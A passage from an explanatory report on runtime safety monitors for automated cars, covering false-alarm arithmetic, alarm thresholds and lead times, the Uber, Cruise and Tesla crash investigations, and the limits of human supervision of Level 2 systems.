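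Without calibration, these models can miss most unsafe cases. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested two models on unfamiliar scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA. Their raw output identified about 5 and 39 per cent of the unsafe cases. The researchers then calculated a risk score from each model's internal data and set the alarm threshold using labelled examples similar to the current scene, aiming to catch about 90 per cent of unsafe cases. The resulting monitors caught 89.6 and 88.4 per cent.

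This calibration is reliable in new scenes only if they are statistically similar to the labelled examples. The researchers acknowledge that frames from one drive resemble each other too closely and that the new scenarios differ from the old. Their method cut the false-alarm rate by 44 and 55 percentage points compared with a version without the learned score, so for one of the models that simpler version must have flagged more than half of the safe cases.

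*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a monitor for Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5, which generates a short explanation of what it is about to do and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The monitor uses a language model to score how well the explanation and the path match, from 1 to 5. In one case, the path follows the lane change described in the explanation. In another, the car turns left into the kerb, which the explanation does not mention.

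Comparing the path with the text is harder on a bend. In one case, the text described a small move to the left, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original direction. The text was correct, because the car had moved left within its lane while the road curved right. Adding the car's position in its lane to the monitor's input improved the results with all four language models.

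On 100 cases with sound explanations, the best version, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. An autoencoder that looked for novelty flagged at most 3 of the 9 unsafe paths. Nine unsafe paths are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and a 20 per cent false-alarm rate is very high for a system that would interrupt someone.

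### Why most alarms would be false

On the road, failures are much rarer than in these tests. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal scenes, and that one scene in 10,000 is a failure. In a million scenes, it produces:

| | Failures | Normal scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The share of alarms that are real is

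$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

so more than 99 alarms in 100 are false. If each scene lasts ten seconds, the driver gets an alarm about every 17 minutes, while a real failure occurs once in 28 hours of driving. To make half the alarms real, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of its value, without missing more failures.

The results of Xiong and colleagues show this effect. With the alarm level set to catch half of UniAD's collisions, 95 per cent of RiskMonitor's alarms were real in the NeuroNCAP simulator, where about half of the samples led to a collision. In the nuScenes recordings, where only 8 per cent of samples led to a collision, 63 per cent of alarms were real. The false-alarm rates calculated from these figures are nearly the same, at 2.7 per cent of safe samples in NeuroNCAP and 2.6 per cent in nuScenes, so nearly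 all of the difference comes from how common collisions were. If the monitor kept its nuScenes detection and false-alarm rates where one scene in 10,000 was dangerous, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

By the same arithmetic, the 12 per cent rate that Adejumo and colleagues report would mean an alarm about every 80 seconds. Their clips show unusual situations, so the rate on an ordinary commute could well be lower. To measure it, the researchers would need many hours of uneventful driving, which test sets rich in failures cannot provide.

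### Where to set the alarm level

Most monitors produce a score, and engineers choose how high it must be to trigger an alarm. A low level catches more failures and causes more needless alarms. The table uses the figures for RiskMonitor on UniAD, scaled to 10,000 frames of which 809 are failures:

| Share of failures caught | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
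| 30% | 243 | 566 | 19 | 93% |
| 50% | 405 | 404 | 237 | 63% |
| 70% | 566 | 243 | 955 | 37% |

Moving from 30 to 50 per cent catches 162 more failures but adds 218 false alarms. The next step catches about as many more failures but adds more than 700 false alarms. The remaining failures look increasingly like normal driving, so catching each one brings more false alarms.

The best level depends on what the alarm sets off. If the monitor's score is a reliable probability $p$ of failure, an alarm is worthwhile when

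$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of a needless alarm and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed failure that an alarm would have prevented. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly, the car should react to a risk of one in a thousand. Easing off the accelerator is cheap, so the monitor can trigger it often. An emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash, and a request to a driver loses force each time it turns out to be needless.

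Yu and colleagues similarly suggest using their strictest setting for disruptive reactions such as a fallback manoeuvre. At that setting, 77 to 88 per cent of the lane-aware monitor's alarms were correct, but it caught only 27 to 42 per cent of the mismatches between text and path. At the loosest setting, the monitors caught at least 88 per cent of mismatches, but fewer than half of the alarms were correct, which is good enough for marking a plan for later review.

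Waiting for a second alarm is another way to reduce false ones, and it adds little delay because consecutive plans are only a tenth of a second apart. With one of the smaller language models, requiring two flagged plans in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58 to 88 per cent, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 per cent.

A monitor with good test scores may do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot-control models, compared what happened with and without an intervention across more than 128,000 simulated continuations. Some monitors that did well on the usual measures made outcomes worse overall after the researchers accounted for false alarms, timing, the rarity of failures and the drawbacks of intervening. Driving researchers should run the same kind of test, since a needless stop in traffic is probably more dangerous than a needless pause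 by a robot arm.

### Confident errors and shared blindness

When the software steadily and confidently labels an overturned lorry as open road, the error is hard to detect because the car's world model is consistent, though false. The camera works normally, and the models in an ensemble trained on similar images may all label the lorry as road. The predicted scene matches the observed one, the planned path is smooth, and the reachability check counts the space the lorry occupies as free. Several of these monitors would react if the label flickered between "lorry" and "road" from frame to frame.

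The audit by Advani and colleagues gives some support for this. Their monitors predicted disagreement with the human driver with an AUROC of up to 0.924, but reached only about 0.70 when predicting that a plan would pass within a metre of a real vehicle or pedestrian. That outcome depends on what is actually around the car, including anything the planner has misplaced or missed. Their test of LaneSegNet measured only lanes the network had drawn, so the good results don't extend to lanes it missed.

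Comparing the car's planned path with its verbal explanation does not solve the problem either, because the explanation can be wrong. Yu and colleagues judged 50 of Alpamayo's 150 explanations unreliable, and 43 of those misdescribed the scene. One described a vehicle as directly ahead when it was in the next lane. If the path fits the false description, the monitor finds no mismatch. The researchers had people remove such cases before testing the monitor, but a car on the road would have to identify them itself.

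Wang and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of shared perception. They ran their monitor once with a world model built from camera images and once with the simulator's true positions:

| Reduction in violations per kilometre | Camera-based world model | True positions |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stop signs and red lights | 51% | 100% |
| Collisions | 51% | 57% |
| Dangerous standstills | 75% | 83% |

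Perception errors explain everything the monitor missed at stop signs and red lights, but giving it everyone's exact position prevented only slightly more collisions. The remaining collisions probably came from wrong predictions of how others would move or from hazards that arose too late to avoid, and better sensors would not remove either cause.

Independent sensors help a good deal. Lidar detects a lorry across the lane as a solid surface even if the software doesn't recognise it as a lorry, so a simple rule against driving into solid surfaces can stop the car even when the software has confidently mislabelled the object. But the same rule may also stop the car unnecessarily for a cloud of spray or an empty bag.

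How much a second sensor adds depends on how often both fail together. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss one in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of the camera's misses have a cause that also affects the lidar, such as heavy spray. Both then miss about

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

That is 20 times better than one sensor and 50 times worse than the estimate that assumes the sensors fail independently. A shared cause of failure can also be in the software. If one network combines both sensors' data and was not trained on overturned lorries, it may discard a correct lidar measurement of one. A separate sensor therefore needs a separate path through the software, at least for the decision to brake. Even then, a second sensor on the car does not help with objects hidden from view.

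An observer outside the car is more independent. In *Infrastructure-based End-to-End Learning and Prevention of Driver Failure*, Buckman, Sreeram and colleagues (2023) used a traffic light to monitor approaching cars in a one-tenth-scale model city. Twice a second, a network received each car's position and direction and estimated whether something was wrong with the car. One fault they introduced made the lane detector place the lane lines too far to one side, much like the old lane at the roadworks. The car's own model placed it in the centre of the lane, but the car's path towards the junction revealed the error.

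The network was 84 per cent accurate, and the traffic light warned other cars rather than the faulty one. A motion-capture system supplied exact positions, which a real junction would have to estimate with its own cameras or radar, and few roads have such equipment. The method also works only if the error affects the car's driving well before the junction. A car heading smoothly towards an undetected barrier would look normal until very late.

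### Which monitors give seconds of notice

Notice is the time from the alarm to the last moment at which someone can act on it, and computing time shortens it. With their lane-aware monitor, Yu and colleagues measured median computing times of 0.1 seconds for a model built to output only a decision, 3.75 seconds for a large language model that reasons in text, and 30.5 seconds for a small one running on their own hardware. The slowest answer arrives long after the car has driven the 6.4-second path. A simple rule-based comparison took 2 milliseconds but was the least accurate.

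| Monitor | Notice before the hazard | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | Seconds to minutes in thickening fog, none for a sudden fault | How quickly the sensor degrades |
| Cross-check with map or second sensor | About 5.5 seconds at 130 km/h for a mismatch 200 metres ahead | Sensor range and speed |
| Ensembles and novelty | Up to a few seconds, and sometimes none | How early the difficult part of the scene is in view |
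| Prediction against observation | Often a second or less | The other road user must first do something unexpected |
| Learned predictors | Up to 2 or 3 seconds | How far ahead the training labels look |
| Reachability check | About a tenth of a second to begin braking | It triggers when the last safe stop is about to disappear |
| Vision-language models | Up to a few seconds, minus 0.1 to 30 seconds of computing | Speed of the model |

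The values for ensembles, predictions and language models are rough because they vary widely with the scene. Few of these methods can provide the ten seconds' warning that UNECE gives a Level 3 driver before the car may begin to stop. A learned predictor's two or three seconds are often enough for the car to brake by itself, but a person who needs three seconds to respond would have no time left for the manoeuvre. Ten seconds or more are realistic mainly for problems that develop slowly, such as fog that thickens over several kilometres, or that someone has already reported, such as roadworks on an up-to-date map.

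## What investigations found when cars misread the road

In tests, runtime monitors catch many of a planner's failures. On the road, most of the public evidence comes from crashes. A car that detects its mistake in time usually doesn't crash, so we can't use crash reports to estimate how often cars detect their own errors. But investigators can sometimes reconstruct, to a fraction of a second, what a car's world model contained while it was wrong and what warning the car gave.

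### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 71 km/h. A test operator sat at the wheel to supervise the system. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, well away from any crosswalk.

The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB, the US transport safety board, reconstructed how the software classified her from then on:

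| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
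| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Uber's software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. After each change, it treated the woman as a new, stationary object. Even when a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that she would move alongside the car rather than across its path, because it projected the paths of vehicles and bicycles along their lane.

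The software could predict that an object would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that object as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman crossing as one. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes this to a design that did not account for jaywalkers.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But its changing labels for the object were evidence of a problem, since a real object does not turn from a vehicle into a bicycle. A monitor that counted such changes could have raised an alarm a few seconds before the impact. The investigators don't report how often labels also changed in harmless situations, so it is unclear how useful the monitor would have been.

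The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed the car to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this pause, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the car checked the hazard and looked for another path, but it did not alert the operator. Afterward, it was allowed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

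In the handover inequality, detection took 4.4 seconds and the warning took another second, which left 0.2 seconds for the takeover. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact, before any alert, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The Nation Thailand quotes the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system. The board also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators.

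An earlier alert on the same trip suggests that a timely warning might have helped. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If an alert had sounded when the car first detected the woman, and the operator had responded as quickly, the operator would have been in control 2.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 48 metres from the woman, and braking at roughly 4 m/s² would have stopped it in time. However, a single response is weak evidence of how quickly the operator would have reacted to a second alert.

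Uber's setup also switched off an independent safeguard, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, kept Volvo's braking active, ended action suppression and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed.

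When Uber replayed the crash data through its revised software, it classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This suggests that the sensors had collected enough information and that the fault was in how the original software used it. The result doesn't show how the revised software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied.

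### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless Cruise robotaxi made its most damaging error after it had already hit a pedestrian. The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side from a traffic light while a woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and was standing in front of the Nissan, blocked by oncoming traffic, when the Nissan hit her and knocked her into the robotaxi's path.

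*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. But its software did not account for a possible collision between them, and the robotaxi later sped up slightly. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi stopped tracking her reliably.

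A woman entered the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to Exponent, the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked at that moment. It sent its braking command about half a second later, after detecting an obstacle it had not identified, and hit her at 30 km/h.

Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic". Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman replies that a pedestrian trapped in traffic beside the car was already a sign of danger. His argument is stronger, because the car could have slowed down near her without predicting exactly where she would land. Exponent itself lists the car's failure to anticipate that she might re-enter its lane as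 a contributing factor.

After the impact, events unfolded as follows:

| Time after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The software wrongly identifies a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over the woman |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
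| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 s | The software detects wheel slip and starts to bring the car to a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

The car's software registered a side collision but not a person under the car. It worked out the point of impact from its tracking of nearby objects, but the woman was mostly hidden from the lidar just before the collision. The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was a big enough deal to fix the cars* quotes Exponent's finding that the lidar could see only her raised leg. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software misjudged its position, which also contributed to its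 decision to move.

The car detected that something was wrong but interpreted it as a problem with its wheels. The wheel check probably limited the injuries, because without it Cruise's design would have allowed the car to continue for up to 30 metres while looking for a place to stop. The check worked because it didn't depend on the software that had lost track of the woman. However, it detected the problem late and only indirectly, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

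The car had nobody in it to warn, and the remote staff were too late to stop it moving again. One of them watched a delayed video that showed the woman being thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote person's approval before it moved again. That seems right after any collision that may involve a pedestrian, because a 30-second wait at the kerb matters little compared with the risk of injuring someone further. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have stopped to find out what had happened.

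Cruise had designed the pullover as a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the car planned it from the same faulty world model, so the manoeuvre was faulty too. The earlier formula for a driverless car's risk has separate terms for undetected errors and dangerous stops, whereas in this case an undetected error caused the dangerous stop.

The car also moved off because its rules allowed it to pull over after some collisions instead of staying where it was. Cruise explained in its recall filing with NHTSA that the response depended on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. The car could choose the wrong response if a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of it. The recall, filed on 7 November 2023, covered software on 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

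The remote staff's knowledge took hours to spread through the company. According to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California regulator, the first company-wide message about the dragging went out at 3.45 am, more than six hours after the crash. Over 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise met officials later that day. Cruise showed or tried to show the officials the full video, but in several meetings connection problems probably prevented them from seeing it clearly, and Cruise didn't mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The law firm found no proof of intentional deception, but its clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators.

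### Tesla's degradation detection

Uber's and Cruise's cars belonged to small fleets that the companies controlled, while NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns a driver-supervised system in millions of private cars.

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone for Full Self-Driving (FSD). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk explaining that vision had become so good that radar only added noise. At the same time, Tesla introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating how well this software works in glare, fog and airborne dust.

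NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one, a 2021 Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged hit and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By the time the agency closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one and another that caused an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes these crashes.

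In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, where the alert was missing or came too late for the driver to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

The system's world model showed a clear road ahead when there was a vehicle on it. The cameras missed the vehicle, and the software that was supposed to detect poor visibility also failed. The same poor visibility may have caused both failures. A driver who relied on the absence of an alert would have been wrong about both the road and the system's condition.

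Tesla started to develop an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even if we accept that estimate, the result is weak, because an earlier alert might have affected a crash without preventing it, and Tesla doesn't claim any effect on the other six.

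Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed a more ambitious remedy, "direct photon counting", which it claimed eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its camera system. When NHTSA closed the first stage, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. The agency has since asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the hardware and software versions that use photon counting. Better processing of the camera's raw signal could plausibly help with glare, but fog and dust are a different problem because they scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

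On the day it closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's detection software. It is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. Jalopnik describes an engineering analysis as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall. NHTSA has not yet concluded that there is a defect.

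The real number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. We also can't conclude that the crash rate is low from nine crashes among more than three million cars without knowing how far those cars drove with FSD in poor visibility and how often their drivers prevented a crash.

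Radar might have helped in some of these cases, since fog and glare affect it much less than they affect a camera. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of a camera-only system's limits. The document's contents aren't public. Extra sensors are not enough, though, since Uber's car in the Tempe crash had radar and lidar, and both detected the woman in time.

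### The four intervals

NHTSA's published findings give no times in seconds. "Immediately before" a crash could mean half a second, which is useless to a driver, or three seconds, which might be enough for some. In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for four intervals, for each condition that makes the system hand control to the driver:

| Interval | From | To | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
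| 1 | The glare, fog or dust comes into view | The system recognises reduced visibility | How long the car drives on poor data without detecting it |
| 2 | Recognition | The decision to stay engaged or disengage | How long the system takes to choose a response |
| 3 | First detection | An alert to the driver | How long the car has information that the driver lacks |
| 4 | The alert | Disengagement | How long the system keeps driving while the driver prepares |

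Intervals 2 and 3 both start when the system detects the problem, so they overlap and we should not add them together. Short values are better for the first three, but a longer fourth interval can help the driver, provided the system can still drive safely during it. The driver's warning before a hazard is

$$T_{\text{warning}} = H - I_1 - I_3$$

where $H$ is the time from when the obscurity comes into view to when the car would reach the hazard, and $I_1$ and $I_3$ are the first and third intervals.

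Suppose a car at 100 km/h approaches a dust cloud visible 250 metres ahead, with a stationary lorry 50 metres inside it. The car would reach the lorry in 10.8 seconds. If the system recognises the dust after three seconds and alerts the driver half a second later, the driver has 7.3 seconds to respond. If it recognises the dust only on entering the cloud, after nine seconds, the same half-second delay leaves the driver 1.3 seconds. A test that measured only the delay between recognition and alert would give the same result in both cases.

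For each crash, NHTSA also wants the time between the last visibility alert and the collision, and the number and type of alerts during that drive. The number matters because the last alert may have been a repetition. If a driver was first alerted ten seconds before a crash and again one second before it, the time of the last alert alone would greatly understate how much warning the driver had. The times of all the alerts would be more informative.

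The agency counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it. If the system disengages two seconds before impact, or the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment, the person is technically driving when the car crashes. Counting only crashes in which FSD was engaged at impact would therefore leave out handovers that came too late.

Intervals from crashes alone would not show how well the detection software works, so NHTSA has requested counts of correct detections, missed conditions and false alarms for two versions of the software, and the threshold at which each version triggers. It also wants monthly mileage in each driving mode, and the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could use these figures to compare the software with the monitors tested in research, and to estimate how often it fails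 on the road rather than only in a selection of crashes.

False alarms are probably a large part of the explanation, as they were at Uber. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert may be justified if most such alerts are harmless, but a driver who is looking away could miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA wants to see the studies behind the decision.

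In the letter, Tesla is also asked whether public statements about the system are accurate, including Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". If Tesla says they are, that answer will be difficult to reconcile with a list of conditions that the system cannot recognise.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. No reply, recall or closure of the case appears to have become public since then. Tesla may still have replied, because the agency lets companies request confidential treatment for business information.

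### Teslas that stopped in live lanes

In the visibility crashes, the cars failed to react to something on the road. In two fatal crashes reported in September 2026, a car may instead have stopped for no good reason.

Popa describes two crashes, drawing on reporting by Electrek. At about 9.25 pm on 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of the I-4 motorway in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the 43-year-old driver. Just after 3 am on 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on the Loop 202 motorway in Mesa, Arizona. A Ford F-350 pickup hit it from behind, and its driver also died.

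Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports to NHTSA, which list a speed of zero and a driver assistance system verified as engaged. The crashes are therefore unlikely to have been ordinary breakdowns with the system switched off. The reports don't show why the cars stopped, and Tesla redacted the crash descriptions, which might have explained it.

Several explanations fit the remaining evidence, and only the first requires the car to have misread the road. The software may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a model mismatch. The driver may have fallen asleep or become ill, and the car may have correctly detected that nobody was responding and deliberately stopped, but in a place where other vehicles could hit it. The system may have detected a fault and had no way to leave the lane, or there may have been a real obstacle in front of the car.

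The public records don't show whether either driver received an alert, was awake or tried to move the car, or how long the cars had been stationary. The duration matters because a driver has no real chance to respond if the car stops one second before a lorry reaches it, whereas an alert driver would probably have moved off or switched the system off within a minute. The crashes show that a stop in a live lane can be deadly, but not whether Tesla's software detected a mismatch or caused one.

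In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on further filings that list one of Tesla's systems as engaged, and raised the same problem of redacted records. That a system was engaged does not necessarily mean it caused the crash. To establish the cause, investigators would need the video, the alert log and the car's planned path, all of which NHTSA has requested from Tesla for the crashes in poor visibility.

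## Whether people can supervise a system that rarely fails

The safety of a Level 2 car depends on its driver catching the errors the software misses. Better software makes those errors rarer, but drivers may also miss a larger share of them, because people tend to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

### Why better automation makes supervision harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator's remaining job is to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes the operator worse at both.

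Taking over becomes harder because skills fade without practice, and because someone who has not been controlling a process knows less about its current state. The situation is also likely to be unusual, since the machine would otherwise have handled it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge's account of monitoring drew on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded from this research that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens.

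The comparison with driving is imperfect. Watching a road is more varied than watching a dial, and most owners of Level 2 cars still drive manually part of the time, so their ordinary driving skills should fade slowly. But a driver may have only five seconds to work out what has gone wrong, whereas a plant operator may have minutes.

People are also more likely to miss a hazard when hazards are rare, even if they are looking. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) reviews two laboratory studies of this. In one, half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and people could detect 80 per cent of the hazards in clips lasting less than half a second. In the other, only one scene in 100 contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57 per cent of the hazards. The difference is large, although the results are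 not directly comparable because the length of the clips in the first study was adjusted to keep accuracy at 80 per cent.

How much this matters depends on how good the driver was to begin with. Suppose a software update divides the system's error rate by $k$, while the share of errors that the driver misses rises from $m$ to $m'$. The car becomes safer only if

$$m' < k\,m$$

A driver can miss at most all of the errors, so $m'$ cannot exceed 1, and the update is certain to help if $k > 1/m$. For a driver who already misses 57 per cent of errors, an update that halves the errors is enough. The careful driver in the earlier example misses one error in 100, so the software would have to improve more than a hundredfold to be certain of making the car safer. A smaller improvement could make the car more dangerous if the driver stopped paying attention.

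### What drivers do while the car steers

Studies of everyday driving largely support Bainbridge on attention. According to the NTSB, many have found that drivers handle phones and car screens more, and look away for longer at a time, when a Level 2 system is on than when they drive manually. In one study, drivers did this considerably more with a carmaker's newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its older one. This comes close to a direct test of Bainbridge's argument, because drivers were less attentive when using the better system.

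In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, owners of three makers' systems said they were more likely to do other things at the wheel when the system was on, and believed this was safer than doing the same things while driving manually. Depending on the make, 12 to 52 per cent of owners were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

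However, looking away more often does not necessarily lead to more crashes, since drivers may do it mainly when the road is easy. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides some support for this. They recorded 21 Teslas over about 180,000 kilometres with Autopilot on, examined nearly 19,000 occasions when it was switched off, and concluded that the drivers had stayed vigilant enough to handle the difficult situations they met. But early versions of Autopilot often needed correcting, which may have kept drivers alert, and 21 cars are too few to measure how often drivers miss a rare and dangerous failure.

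Crash rates have not clearly shown that Level 2 systems make driving safer or more dangerous. The IIHS compared Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had a Level 2 system with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic braking and lane departure warnings. After accounting for factors such as headlight quality, it found that the cars with Level 2 did not crash less often, and it concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. This is evidence against a large safety benefit, but it does not show that the systems cause harm. The systems studied were also fairly old, and newer ones may make fewer errors but distract drivers more.

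### How a car judges whether the driver is watching

A typical driver-monitoring camera uses infrared light so that it can work at night. Software locates the driver's face and eyes, estimates which way the head and pupils point, and extends that direction as a line through a model of the cabin. If the line meets the windscreen, the system counts the driver as looking at the road. If sunglasses hide the eyes, it may have to rely on the position of the head. Sensors in the steering wheel detect a hand's touch or the small turning force it applies. A force sensor may miss a driver who holds the wheel very still, and the system may count a daydreaming driver as engaged because a hand is resting on the wheel.

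Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free system for mapped motorways, uses such measurements to decide when to warn the driver. In the version the NTSB investigated, a driver who looked away continuously for five seconds received an alert on the instrument panel, usually with a chime. If the driver still did not look up, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually braked to 10 km/h or to a stop. But looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds normally reset the five-second timer, so the system did not detect a series of shorter distractions.

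Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. The car must give an alert when the driver looks away for three seconds. It must also detect when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

Even a perfect measurement of gaze would not show whether a driver has understood the scene or intends to brake. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable system on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When an obstacle finally appeared, either a stationary car or a large bag, 21 of them drove into it while looking at it, although the researchers had explained the system's limits beforehand. Many of these drivers had expected the car to deal with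 the obstacle. People may feel safer on a test track than in traffic, so the share who crash on a real road could well be lower.

Some drivers also deceive monitoring systems deliberately. The IIHS has included resistance to this in its ratings of Level 2 systems.

### The BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia

In early 2024, two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart. Three people died. NTSB recovered data from both cars, so we know more about these drivers' last seconds than about those in most Level 2 crashes:

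| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 120 km/h, limit 113 km/h | 117 km/h, limit 72 km/h in a work zone |
| What the Ford hit | A Honda in the centre lane | A Hyundai in the left lane, which it pushed into a Toyota |
| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota |
| Longest possible clear view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
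| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | Navigation screen for 4 seconds, road for 1 | Road throughout |
| System's assessment of the driver | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |
| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |

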